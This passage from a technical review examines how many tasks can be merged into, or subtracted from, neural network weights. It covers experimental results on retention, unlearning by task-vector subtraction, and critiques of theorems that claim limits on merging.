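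The size of the tail, A(N), would show an effect specific to merging more clearly, but it hardly changed in most domains. From 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the fitted A(N) fell by about 43% for code, 11% for analysis, and less than 4% for each of the other seven domains. The number of experts needed to come within 0.01 of the floor fell from eight to five for code but stayed at about 18 for biology. The biology figure is an extrapolation, since the study trained only half that many experts.

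An additional experiment went beyond nine domains, using one Llama model with 3 billion weights and 16 experts, including ones for Japanese, Korean, medicine and emotion recognition. Average loss fell from 0.777 with two experts to 0.733 with four, 0.687 with eight and 0.644 with all 16. The researchers report that the same law holds, but each doubling of the number of experts lowered the loss by about 0.045, whereas with b = 0 each doubling should bring half the gain of the one before. The formula fits these averages only if b is around 5 or 6, which is too large to be a small correction. The derivation also predicts that different choices of experts give more similar results as k grows, but here the variance between choices doubled from two experts to six before it began to fall.

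### Single skills in merges of five

Benchmark scores from the same study show what happened to individual skills. The researchers merged up to five experts, covering mathematics, code, instruction-following, safety and other languages. Mean accuracy over all the benchmarks rose from 41.1% for single experts to 46.9% for the merge of all five on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and from 37.5% to 38.8% on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. The averages rise because each expert on its own is poor at the other four jobs. Comparing the merge of five with the best expert for each skill gives a different result:

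| Skill | 8 billion: expert | Merge | Kept | 3 billion: expert | Merge | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 46.8 | 27.2 | 58% | 27.4 | 7.0 | 26% |
| School maths | 83.5 | 67.9 | 81% | 68.2 | 33.4 | 49% |
| Programming | 54.3 | 42.1 | 78% | 41.5 | 30.5 | 73% |
| Following instructions | 54.5 | 25.1 | 46% | 35.1 | 23.1 | 66% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 81.6 | 42.8 | 52% | 89.1 | 35.6 | 40% |

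Both models lost much of every skill in the table, even as their average scores improved. The larger model kept a bigger share of four of the five skills, most clearly in mathematics. This is better evidence for an effect of size than the loss curves, because the table tracks each expert's own skill. However, the two models come from different releases and have different experts, and the percentages include what each base model could already do.

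### Larger models that merged no better

In the eight-task GLUE merges by Cao and colleagues, larger models did better in one family and worse in two. These are the average losses under plain averaging, as a percentage of the experts' accuracy:

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (3, 7 and 14 billion weights) | 13.7 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Llama (3 and 8 billion) | 17.3 | – | 22.0 |
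| T5 (0.2, 0.8 and 3 billion) | 29.0 | 26.3 | 20.0 |

Most of the rise in Qwen's average loss comes from WNLI, a pronoun task with 71 questions and trick answers. The loss on that task went from 48% to 75% to 85%. Without it, the average loss is nearly flat, at 8.8%, 9.2% and 9.6%. Having nearly five times as many weights seems to have brought no benefit on these tasks.

Even the improvement in T5 depends on the tasks. When Yadav and colleagues merged seven other language tasks with TIES in 2023, retention was 89% on T5-base and 87% on T5-large. Horoi and colleagues tested whether larger models tolerate long training better by comparing three T5 sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights. At every size, task arithmetic merges were most accurate when the experts had trained for an intermediate number of steps, and got worse with more training.

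Zhu and colleagues measured interference more directly, though only between two task vectors at a time. At several model sizes, they measured how much more non-additive change came from merging code with safety than from merging code with maths. If a shortage of weights caused this difference, it should shrink in larger models. On code prompts, the difference was 6.2 points at 0.5 billion weights, 6.0 at 1.5 billion and 9.5 at 7 billion. On instruction prompts, it rose from 5.3 to 7.6 to 10.6.

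The researchers conclude that a simple capacity bottleneck doesn't fit these results. That is reasonable for pairs, but the figures are differences between two merges, so we can't tell from them whether interference as a whole went up or down. On safety prompts, the difference was largest in the smallest model. On code prompts, the difference was smaller in a Llama model with 8 billion weights (4.9 points) than in the smallest Qwen model. Size clearly isn't the only factor. We also can't infer from pairs what happens with eight or twenty tasks.

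### Raising the rank of the adapters

Another way to add capacity is to raise a LoRA adapter's rank, which gives it more trainable weights. According to the estimate for random directions, this should also increase interference, since a higher-rank update responds to more of the inputs from other tasks.

Horoi and colleagues merged adapters trained on eight image tasks. Raising the adapters' rank from 16 to 256 made the merged models more accurate at every length of training. Long training also reduced their accuracy less at higher ranks.

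*Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* (2025) offers an explanation. An adapter limited to a few directions tends to use the dominant directions of the pre-trained model, so different tasks end up using the same ones. A full-rank update can use more directions. If this is right, the estimate fails for adapters because it assumes that each task's directions are random. The explanation also fits the high scores of fully fine-tuned image models. On ViT-L/14, the paper reports 98.2% retention for Iso-C, a method that adds up the updates and then makes all directions of the sum equally strong.

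Extra rank helps only if the merge preserves it. Cutting a merge of T adapters back to the rank of one adapter keeps about 1/T of their combined directions, even if every adapter's rank is doubled. *Model Merging Does Not Require Uniform LoRA Ranks* (2026) makes this point about methods that cut the merged update back to the highest rank among the experts. It adds that the best rank differs between domains, so if a merging method requires one shared rank, at least one expert must use a rank that isn't best for it.

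Rank seems to have less influence on which pieces of knowledge survive. Rahamim and colleagues tested single facts and found that they merged best when the base model was already close to getting them right. The pattern was similar for adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 on a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, and the general trend also appeared at rank 256.

### Merging in released models

Developers of large models do merge weights, but often for a purpose that doesn't test how many tasks a model can hold. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* cites Llama 3 and Gemma 2, both from 2024, as examples of merging checkpoints from different data versions, training settings or training stages, which makes the final model more robust. These checkpoints all do much the same job, so averaging them dilutes little of what they learned.

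Merging experts in different subjects is a separate use, and the only one that raises the question of how many tasks a model can hold. According to the same study, earlier experiments with models of about 13 billion weights had combined only two or three experts. Developers can also train a model further after merging a handful of experts, so the quality of the finished model is weak evidence of how much the merge itself preserved.

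### Task count against parameter count

None of these studies measured how the maximum number of tasks changes with model size, because none kept adding tasks at several sizes until merging failed. The PaLM-2 results allow a rough estimate if a retention threshold is chosen for success. With an instruction-tuned base and a 90% threshold, the models with 1 and 8 billion parameters succeed with two experts but fail with four, while those with 24 and 64 billion succeed with all eight. At 80%, every size succeeds with eight. Without instruction tuning, no size reaches 90% even with two experts. The number of tasks therefore depends on the threshold and the base model at least as much as on size.

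Image models give a second rough comparison. With TSV-Merge, the method that separates tasks' directions, Gargiulo and colleagues reached 92.3% retention for 8 tasks on ViT-B/32 and 92.5% for 20 tasks on ViT-L/14. The larger model has about three times as many weights and held two and a half times as many tasks at about the same retention. Its layers are only a third wider (1,024 against 768), so the number of tasks grew more than the estimate for random directions predicts. But ViT-L/14 starts from a higher accuracy, which raises its retention before any merging, and two models are too few to show whether the number of tasks grows linearly with model size or as its square root.

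A proper test would add the same tasks in the same order to several sizes of one model family. It would measure the share of each expert's improvement that remains, and train a joint model at every step to check whether the weights themselves had run out of capacity.

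## How many behaviours can be removed by subtraction?

No experiment has found a fixed number. One method removed ten image categories from a CLIP model with no more harm to the model than removing the first, while a robot-control model lost every skill after three subtractions. Most of the evidence comes from removing a single behaviour, and the few tests of repeated removal stop at about ten.

One kind of removal has no limit, since subtracting a vector that a merge included simply undoes the addition. The difficult case is a behaviour that the model learned some other way, in pre-training or in joint training with other tasks. The model then contains no separate vector to take out, so researchers train an expert on the unwanted behaviour and move the weights away from it:

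θ_edited = θ_base − λτ

### Choosing how far to move

If adding τ makes the model better at reading digits, subtracting it will probably make the model worse, but no training run has tested the resulting weights, so we don't know in advance how much to subtract. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) points out that once the target behaviour has gone, increasing λ only does more damage to everything else. In its tests on image models, once λ passed 1, control tasks lost accuracy about as fast as the target task, or faster.

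Researchers therefore choose λ by watching accuracy on a control task. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues chose the λ that reduced accuracy on the target task the most while keeping at least 95% of the model's original accuracy on the control task. A model that starts at 75.5% on the control task must stay above 71.7%.

How much subtraction can make a model forget without harming its other abilities depends on the model. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, one model lost 14.8 points on the target tasks for each point it lost on a control task, while another lost only 4.7.

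### The single removals of 2022

Ilharco and colleagues made eight edited versions of CLIP, each by subtracting the vector for one of their eight image tasks. On ViT-L/14, average accuracy on the removed task fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. Random guessing would average about 5% on the removed tasks, so subtraction did not completely remove the models' ability to do them.

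A random vector with the same length as the task vector in each layer reduced target accuracy only to 60.9%, but also reduced accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, to 72.9%. Much of the damage to the control task may therefore come from how far the weights move rather than in which direction. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on the target task, cut target accuracy to 3.9% but also cut ImageNet accuracy to 16.3%.

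The same paper tested subtraction on the language model GPT-2 Large. A copy of the model trained on toxic comments produced toxic text 57% of the time. Subtracting that copy's vector from the original model reduced toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9 (lower is better).

Each of these results comes from a model with one behaviour removed. They don't show that one CLIP model could lose all eight tasks and still score 72.9% on ImageNet.

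### Forgetting more at the same control score

Subtraction removes more of a target task, with the same loss of accuracy on other tasks, when the model is linearised, meaning that the network is replaced with its tangent at the base weights. With ViT-L/14, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues reduced average target accuracy to 18.0% by ordinary subtraction and to 7.9% by fine-tuning and subtracting in the linearised model. ImageNet accuracy was 72.5% in both cases.

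Inserting ordinary task vectors into the linearised model also helped, leaving target accuracy at 12.1% and ImageNet accuracy at 71.8%. The same substitution had lowered the accuracy of merged models because it made the experts worse, but a weaker expert matters less when the aim is to remove a skill.

*Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning* (Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi, 2025) gets a similar effect without linearising the network. Its method, TaLoS, fine-tunes only the 1 to 10% of weights to which the model's output is least sensitive. Before fine-tuning, it measures each weight's sensitivity as the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's answers.

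In the linear approximation, this keeps interference with other tasks small, because the gradient ∇f(x) on their inputs is close to zero for every weight that τ changes. The expert can still learn its own task because many small effects add up when training pushes them all in a useful direction. TaLoS doesn't need data from the other tasks, since the least sensitive weights are much the same for every task.

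These are the average accuracies on the target task after one removal, under the 95% rule:

| Model | Before removal | Ordinary fine-tuning | Linearised fine-tuning | TaLoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 47.7 | 24.0 | 11.2 | 11.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.8 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 10.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 65.5 | 20.6 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| T5-small | 55.7 | 43.1 | 44.5 | 39.6 |
| T5-base | 53.5 | 40.1 | 40.2 | 38.5 |
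| T5-large | 51.7 | 41.5 | 41.4 | 37.2 |

On images, TaLoS and linearised fine-tuning perform almost equally well. The main advantage of TaLoS is its efficiency. On ViT-L/14, a training step took 0.33 seconds with TaLoS and 1.65 seconds with linearised fine-tuning, and TaLoS used about a third of the memory.

All the methods caused much less forgetting on T5, perhaps because the T5 models were less skilled at the tasks to begin with. Iurada and colleagues conclude instead that language tasks are inherently harder to remove without damaging the control task. But with ordinary fine-tuning on T5-large, the control score fell only from 45.7 to 45.5, still far above the 95% limit, so damage to the control task can't have stopped the forgetting.

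Making task vectors closer to perpendicular can also help. Liu and colleagues add a penalty during fine-tuning that does this, and in one ViT-L/14 setting it lowered accuracy on the target task by a further 10.18 points.

### The cost of removing several at once

A simple model shows how the damage from single removals might add up. Let τ₁, …, τ_S be the vectors to subtract, already multiplied by λ. Suppose that the loss on the control task is quadratic around the base model, with curvature H, and that it has no slope there. Subtracting all the vectors then raises the control loss by

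½(τ₁ + … + τ_S)ᵀ H (τ₁ + … + τ_S)

Expanding the product gives a term ½τᵢᵀHτᵢ for each vector and a term τᵢᵀHτⱼ for each pair. Suppose that every removal costs the same on its own, so each of the first terms equals a. Suppose also that every pair overlaps to the same degree ρ, so each pair adds 2aρ. There are S(S − 1)/2 pairs, which makes the total cost

a(S + S(S − 1)ρ)

Here is that cost as a multiple of a:

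| Behaviours removed | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 | 100 |
| 20 | 20 | 58 | 400 |

With an overlap of 0.1, ten removals increase the control loss by 19a, compared with 10a without overlap. The overlap ρ is a cosine similarity weighted by the curvature of the control loss, so two vectors that are perpendicular in weight space can still have a high ρ if both disturb the same features of the control task. A negative ρ would mean that the removals partly cancel each other's damage.

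In this model, the drop in ImageNet accuracy grows with λ², so keeping the total drop at a requires multiplying every vector by 1/√(S + S(S − 1)ρ). For ten removals with ρ = 0.1, that factor is 0.23. The 2022 removals on ViT-L/14 each lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points, and the 95% rule allows a drop of 3.8. To stay within that limit, ten removals would have to be much weaker, so each target task would keep more of its accuracy.

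Overlap between task vectors increases the damage because each subtraction removes the shared part again. Each task vector again splits into a shared part s and a private part. Ten subtractions remove s ten times, which does 100 times the damage of removing it once. With ρ = 0.1, the shared part accounts for a tenth of the damage from one removal, but for 10a of the 19a from ten removals. Subtracting it only once would reduce the total to 9.1a. For example, ten experts trained on ten kinds of unwanted text may all have learned the same answer format, and subtracting all ten vectors pushes the model away from that format ten times.

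Real losses are not quadratic far from the base model, and real tasks differ in how much they overlap and how much removing them harms the model. The formula therefore can't predict when a particular model will fail, but it gives a baseline for the experiments.

### Subtracting several vectors together

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested combined subtraction directly in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*. They used a robot-control model that had learned ten skills, such as opening a drawer, and counted how often it succeeded in 20 simulated attempts at each skill.

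Removing even one skill often damaged the others. In five of ten cases, subtracting one skill's vector at full strength suppressed that skill and left the others partly working. In three cases the subtraction failed to remove the skill, and in the other two every skill collapsed. For the five successful removals, the researchers then tuned λ and tested new starting positions. The removed skill never succeeded, but the other nine kept only 52% of their original success rate on average, ranging from 78% for the best removal to 4% for the worst.

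To remove k skills together, Wang and colleagues added up the vectors and multiplied the sum by 1/√k. By the formula above, this scaling would keep the damage constant if ρ were zero. But success on the control skills fell to 10% with two removals, and the model failed at everything with three or more. Subtracting two vectors one after the other at full strength also reduced success on all four tested skills to zero, including one that had stayed at 100% after the first subtraction. When the vectors were first made perpendicular, the model still collapsed at full strength. At half strength, it kept the control skill but also succeeded at the targets 15 to 40% of the time.

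A large shared component would explain these failures. Each expert's action module started from its initial weights, so every vector probably includes part of the general ability to control the robot. Under the 1/√k scaling, a component shared by all the vectors grows by a factor of √k, or 1.41 for two removals and 1.73 for three. When the researchers subtracted single vectors at 1.5 times full strength, every skill fell to zero. A collapse between two and three removals is therefore roughly what a shared component would produce.

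Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CATA*, removed many more behaviours by choosing narrower ones. They made CLIP's ViT-B/32 forget ten of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, one at a time, including a species of frog and a breed of dog. They measured a separate task vector for each category from the original model, then combined the vectors much as TIES does, keeping the largest 30% of each vector's entries.

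| Categories removed | Average accuracy on the removed categories | Accuracy on the other categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 59.5 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 53.9 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 53.4 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 55.2 |

The ten categories had averaged 43.2% before removal. Performance on the other categories fell by 5.5 points after the first removal and did not fall further over the next nine. This doesn't contradict the formula, because the formula assumes that the vectors are added up, whereas CATA averages them. The combined update therefore need not get longer as the number of removals rises.

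Averaging can let removed behaviour return. With a plain average of all the vectors, accuracy on the first category was 0% after its own removal but rose to 16% after the fifth removal. Accuracy on the fifth category fell only from 90% to 34%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to conflicting signs. But a plain average of five vectors subtracts only a fifth of each, which could produce the same result without any conflict. Like TIES, CATA leaves zeros and outvoted entries out of its averages, which keeps the remaining entries closer to full strength. Lin and colleagues don't report testing the plain sum, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

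Their results on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, were much worse. Removing five categories from ViT-L/14 reduced accuracy on the others from 74.9% to 50.6%. Removing "bed" also cut accuracy on the related category "wardrobe" from 62% to 23%. When the researchers removed "crab" next, accuracy on "bed" rose from 0% to 26%, and it stayed near that level until they removed "wardrobe" as well.

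### Requests that arrive one at a time

The developer of a language model may have to delete data repeatedly, as users close accounts or copyright holders complain. The usual method with task vectors is to fine-tune the current model on the data to be deleted, subtract the resulting vector, and repeat the process on the edited model for the next request.

*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Phi-1.5, a small language model trained to answer questions about invented authors. The model was given five successive requests, each to forget four of these authors. The table compares plain subtraction with ALKN, the paper's method. "Recall" measures how much of the correct answers about the latest four authors the model still reproduces, and a value of about 0.35 counts as forgotten. "Utility" combines several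 measures of how well the model retains what it should keep.

| Requests | Subtraction: recall | Subtraction: utility | ALKN: recall | ALKN: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.524 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.524 |
| 1 | 0.396 | 0.483 | 0.370 | 0.513 |
| 2 | 0.372 | 0.458 | 0.367 | 0.485 |
| 3 | 0.357 | 0.387 | 0.368 | 0.463 |
| 4 | 0.337 | 0.325 | 0.345 | 0.458 |
| 5 | 0.303 | 0.296 | 0.331 | 0.453 |

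Plain subtraction reduced the model's utility by 43% over five requests. This was 5.5 times the loss from the first request, which would correspond to an overlap of only about 0.03 in the formula. But the researchers halved the learning rate after every request to prevent a collapse, so the later updates were probably smaller and the real overlap is likely higher.

Sequential removal also creates a problem that the formula leaves out. The data in different requests are often similar, so removing the first set partly erases the next. The model then has to relearn the erased material during fine-tuning, which makes the task vector longer, and subtracting this longer vector changes the weights too much. The training signal for a word is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct word. If earlier removals have reduced p from 0.9 to 0.2, the signal is eight times as strong.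 Wuerkaixi and colleagues call the resulting damage "cascading degradation".

ALKN uses gentler training targets for material the model has partly forgotten. It also discourages different requests from changing the same weights, using some examples of what the model should keep. The gentler targets mattered most, since utility after five requests fell to 0.335 without them. A separate test alternated between deleting news articles and Harry Potter books. Switching to unrelated material did less damage than deleting several Harry Potter books in a row, as the overlap term would predict.

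They also compared deleting the data in sequence with deleting it all at once. At equal levels of forgetting, deleting it all at once reduced utility only mildly, while deleting it in sequence reduced utility drastically. So there were weights that had forgotten all the requested data and still worked reasonably well, but sequential deletion didn't reach them. The comparison resembles the one between merging and joint training.

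In an earlier test, reported in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two language models on ten public-domain books, then tried to remove the books one at a time by subtracting a vector for each. They went through all ten books on Llama-3.1-8B but stopped at six on Mistral-7B, because many of the methods compared had collapsed by then. Their own version of subtraction avoided the collapse by changing only the weights most relevant to each book.

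In both studies, the models had recently learned the material through fine-tuning. Knowledge from pre-training may be harder to isolate. None of these sequential tests of task vectors on language models measures how many pieces of that knowledge subtraction could remove.

Results from methods that retrain the model instead of subtracting vectors suggest that the number of unlearning requests isn't the main obstacle. *MUSE* (2024), a benchmark for unlearning, found that several such methods lost much of the model's general performance over four requests. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) repeated the four requests while also training on a larger set of general text, and performance held up well, even with an older kind of method.

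Protecting the rest of the model can weaken the forgetting, though. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), retained knowledge fell by 37.1% between the first and fourth unlearning requests with a standard method, but by only 3.0% when training also separated the model's internal representations of the unwanted material from the rest. However, the forgetting score fell from 0.839 to 0.604 with the separation, while the standard method's score rose from 0.556 to 1.000.

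### Behaviour that is suppressed but still stored

A low score on a removed task doesn't prove that the weights have lost the information. When Wang and colleagues retrained their edited robot model on one removed skill, the model relearned it quickly. This suggests that subtraction had masked the skill without erasing it, though a test on one skill is limited evidence. The suppression may also be incomplete, because no successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%.

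Suppression may be enough for toxic language or an unwanted robot skill, as long as nobody fine-tunes the model again. Deleting private data is a stricter requirement, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not formally guarantee deletion. CLIP stopped recognising ten categories, which shows that subtraction can suppress ten behaviours together, but the number it can erase could be lower.

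## Do the theorems prove that merging must fail beyond some number of tasks?

A counting argument proves that merging must fail beyond some number of tasks, but that number is far higher than the numbers at which merges have failed in experiments. Those failures don't establish a lower limit, because a better method might still have worked, and only a proof could rule that out. Several papers offer theorems about what merging can't do. One claims to bound the number of experts, but its proofs don't support the claim. The sound results in the other papers depend on how the tasks are related, and hardly at all on how many there are.

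### The variance of averaged weights

The claimed bound comes from *Why Do More Experts Fail?* by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the other Wangs in this report. Their 2025 abstract includes the words "we prove that there is an upper bound on model merging". They dropped that sentence from the abstract of the conference version (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), but still claim to prove a "strict constraint" on the number of models and a threshold beyond which more models bring negligible gains. The derivations discussed here are from the 2025 version.

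One theorem concerns variance. Wang and colleagues treat the weight changes of each LoRA expert as random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², and assume the same correlation ρ between every two experts. An average of n experts then has n terms of σ²/n² and n(n − 1) cross terms of ρσ²/n², which add up to a variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.1, this is 0.55 for two experts, 0.25 for six and 0.19 for ten, and it approaches 0.1 as n grows. The algebra is right. They conclude that performance must level off too, but the calculation doesn't involve loss, accuracy or any task.

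A lower variance isn't necessarily an improvement either, because much of the variation between experts is what each one learned. An unmodified base model has an update of zero, so it would beat every merge if a lower variance were always better. In an appendix, the same paper treats a larger variance as a good sign, because it suggests that fine-tuning activated more of the model's abilities.

The bound on n comes from requiring the variance to stay at least Δ above its final value:

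n ≤ σ²(1 − ρ)/Δ

With Δ = 0.01 and the numbers above, the formula allows 90 experts. The main text instead defines Δ as the smallest reduction in variance that each new expert must bring. The nth expert reduces the variance by σ²(1 − ρ)/(n(n − 1)), so this definition allows only 10. Under either definition, the user picks Δ, and a small enough Δ permits any number of experts. The formula is a rule for deciding when another expert is no longer worth the effort. Like the 1/k scaling law of Wang, Gu and colleagues, it describes diminishing returns and contains no term that worsens as n rises.

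### Gaussian width

Another theorem in the paper uses *Gaussian width*, which measures how far a set extends, on average, in random directions. The set here contains all the weights whose loss is within ε of the merged model's loss. Near a minimum this set is an ellipsoid, long in the directions where the loss is flat and short where it is steep. If h₁, h₂, … are the curvatures of the loss in the different directions, the width is about

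√(2ε(1/h₁ + 1/h₂ + …))

with one term for every direction in weight space. For a merge of M experts, Wang and colleagues keep only M of the terms, as if each expert opened up one new direction. The proof gives no reason for this.

They then argue that each expert adds less width than the one before, because the square root is concave. This follows if the terms under the square root are equal. With 2ε = 1 and every curvature equal to 1, the widths for one to four experts are 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2, so the gains shrink. If each new direction instead has a quarter of the previous one's curvature, the terms are 1, 4, 16 and 64, the widths are 1, 2.24, 4.58 and 9.22, and the gains grow. In general, the gains eventually increase whenever 1/h grows faster than linearly with the number of experts.

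The paper's explanation of its experiments suggests this second case. It attributes the plateau to earlier experts covering the high-curvature directions and later ones falling in low-curvature directions, where they can do little to change the loss. In the formula, however, a direction with low curvature contributes more width. The paper's explanation may be right, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

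Shrinking gains wouldn't prove that there is a ceiling. With equal curvatures, the width grows as √M without limit, so a hundred experts have ten times the width of one. A larger width means that the weights can change more before the loss rises much, but it isn't clear that it also means better performance.

### A threshold that no merge can cross

The remaining theorem about numbers is supposed to give the point where performance declines. Let D be the number of weights, k the number that the merged experts have changed, s the distance from the current merge to the merge of all the experts, and rᵢ the radii of the ellipsoid. According to the theorem, decline becomes inevitable once this inequality no longer holds:

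k ≤ D − [r₁²/(s² + r₁²) + r₂²/(s² + r₂²) + …]

The bracket has D − k terms, each between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most D − k and the right-hand side is at least k. The inequality therefore holds for every possible k, and no merge can cross the threshold. For example, with D = 100 and k = 40, the right-hand side is 70 if every fraction is 0.5, and it reaches its minimum of 40 if every fraction is 1.

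The proof also evaluates a merge by comparing its loss with that of the full merge, which combines all the experts. The full merge meets that standard by definition, so the proof can't show that merging everything fails. It shows only that as a partial merge approaches the full one, the remaining experts' changes become redundant.

The theory behind the paper's remedy has a similar problem. The method is meant to make extreme weights more common by replacing each weight w with roughly |w|^γ, keeping its sign, where γ is below 1. But this pulls extreme values in, so that with γ = 0.5, weights of 1 and 9 become 1 and 3. Wang and colleagues derive a distribution for the new weights whose tail falls off faster than a bell curve's, though they describe it as slower in the proof. They report better scores with the method on several tests, but this theory doesn't explain the improvement.

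### Peaks at four to six adapters

The experiments in the paper might still show a decline that the theorems fail to explain. Wang and colleagues combined 2 to 10 LoRA adapters for Gemma-2-2B with two search methods, GENOME and Model Swarms, which try out many combinations of weights and keep those that score well on validation data. They ran each setting five times. Here are four of the twelve results, with the standard deviation between runs:

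| Method and test | 2 adapters | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENOME, competition maths | 11.8 ± 0.5 | 15.8 ± 0.9 | 15.8 ± 0.7 | 15.5 ± 0.3 | 15.4 ± 0.8 |
| GENOME, common sense | 64.5 ± 1.7 | 70.4 ± 0.7 | 71.1 ± 1.0 | 70.1 ± 0.6 | 69.9 ± 0.7 |
| GENOME, general knowledge | 55.3 ± 0.5 | 55.5 ± 0.6 | 55.5 ± 0.3 | 55.5 ± 0.8 | 54.5 ± 0.9 |
| Swarms, emotions in dialogue | 34.5 ± 0.4 | 34.6 ± 0.9 | 34.8 ± 0.5 | 35.3 ± 0.5 | 35.9 ± 1.3 |

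Of the twelve curves, six peak at four adapters, two at six, and two at eight. One is tied between six and eight, and one is still rising at ten. The jump from two adapters to four is clear on several tests, but the decline after the peak is not. The largest fall from a peak to ten adapters is 1.3 points, and none of the falls is statistically significant at the 5% level in t-tests on the published runs, although two come close. Even those two are overstated, because the peak is picked as the highest of five noisy averages.

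So the evidence supports a plateau, but a plateau on these tests is weak evidence about capacity. The adapters were trained on ten parts of a general instruction data set, while the tests measure six broad abilities. Nobody checked whether each adapter's own skill survived. A search over ten adapters can also give some of them almost no influence, so the score can stay level even when most of the adapters contribute very little.

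A smaller experiment with adapters for physics, chemistry, biology, finance and medicine gave equally mixed results. Going from three adapters to five lowered the score for writing physics titles from 56.7 to 55.2 on Gemma, but raised it from 56.3 to 57.1 on a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

### Distances between hidden states

Cao and colleagues, who ran the experiments on merging collapse, offer a theorem about hidden states. Δ is the largest distance between any two experts' hidden states, measured as a root-mean-square difference over the same inputs. The *worst-case distortion* of a merged model is its mean squared distance from the expert it resembles least, and the theorem includes this lower bound:

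worst-case distortion ≥ Δ²/4

If two experts are Δ apart, no model can be closer than Δ/2 to both. This part of the argument holds however the model was made, so it applies equally to a jointly trained model and can't explain why merging does worse than joint training.

The number of experts hardly enters. Suppose that N experts are all the same distance Δ from one another, like the corners of a triangle or a pyramid. The best compromise is the centre, where the distortion is Δ²(N − 1)/(2N):

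| Experts | 2 | 3 | 8 | 100 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest worst-case distortion, as a multiple of Δ² | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.495 | 0.5 |

With Δ fixed, adding more experts to the first two can at most double the minimum, however many are added. More experts matter mainly because one of them may be further from the rest, which raises Δ, as the WNLI expert did.

Cao and colleagues also give a distortion that some merge can reach, Δ²d/(2(d + 1)), where d is the number of values in the hidden state. For large d this is about half of Δ². Their introduction contradicts the theorem by presenting the same quantity as a minimum for every merge. With two experts, for example, the midpoint between them would have a distortion of only Δ²/4.

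Reaching the midpoint requires that averaging the weights also averages the hidden states. Cao and colleagues derive this from *linear mode connectivity*, which they define as every weighted average of the experts having a low loss, but low loss doesn't imply it. Suppose two layers in a row each multiply a hidden value by the same weight a, so that an input of 1 becomes a², and the output ignores the result, so that the loss is the same for every a. Experts with a = 0 and a = 2 have hidden values of 0 and 4, which average to 2, but averaging their weights gives a = 1 and a hidden value of 1. The proof needs an assumption closer to cross-task linearity, which doesn't follow from low loss either.

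Linear mode connectivity is also an awkward assumption for a theory of collapse, because if every average of the experts has a low loss on all the tasks, then merging them has worked.

A deeper difficulty is that high hidden-state distortion doesn't imply failure. Take two experts whose hidden states differ by Δ on every input, and test them on an equal mixture of both tasks' inputs. A merged model with perfect weight disentanglement would copy expert A on A's inputs and expert B on B's. It would do both tasks perfectly, but its distortion would be Δ²/2, because it differs from each expert on half of the inputs. A model whose hidden states are halfway between the experts' on every input has a lower distortion, Δ²/4, and may fail at both tasks. Hidden-state distances may still help predict which merges fail, as Cao and colleagues found, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

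Suppose that a system must reproduce the hidden states of an expert drawn at random from N. According to the last part of the theorem, the system needs no information about which expert was drawn if the permitted distortion is at least the minimum for a single model, and at least log₂N bits if the permitted distortion is any lower. The first half is right, but the second is wrong. If eight experts form two tight groups of four, one bit identifying the group brings the distortion almost to zero, although the theorem requires log₂8 = 3 bits. Getting below the minimum does take some information about the task, which a task label or a router supplies.

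### When addition and subtraction provably work

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, prove that task arithmetic succeeds under certain conditions. They study a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each input is a set of tokens, and each task has its own pattern, which is a direction in the space of tokens. The correct label is +1 if more tokens match the task's pattern than its opposite, and −1 if fewer do. Tokens that match neither don't affect the label.

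The relation between two tasks is the cosine α between their patterns. Tasks are *aligned* if α is positive, *irrelevant* to each other if it is zero, and *contradictory* if it is negative. The merged model is θ_base + τ₁ + λτ₂. Li and colleagues prove that it does well on both tasks if α is at least zero and

λ ≥ 1 − α + β

where β is a small error term. The error on task 1 may also grow by up to |λ|β, so λ can't be too large.

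A linear simplification shows where the condition comes from. Suppose that each task vector adds 1 to the score on its own pattern. The patterns overlap by α, so τ₁ also adds α to the score on task 2, and λτ₂ adds λα to the score on task 1:

task 1: 1 + λα  task 2: α + λ

The training loss is zero only when the score is at least 1. Task 2 reaches 1 if λ ≥ 1 − α, which is the theorem's condition without β. If α = 0.6, a λ of 0.4 is enough, because τ₁ alone gives task 2 a score of 0.6. Task 1 stays at 1 or above only if λα isn't negative. For contradictory tasks, any positive λ lowers task 1's score below 1.

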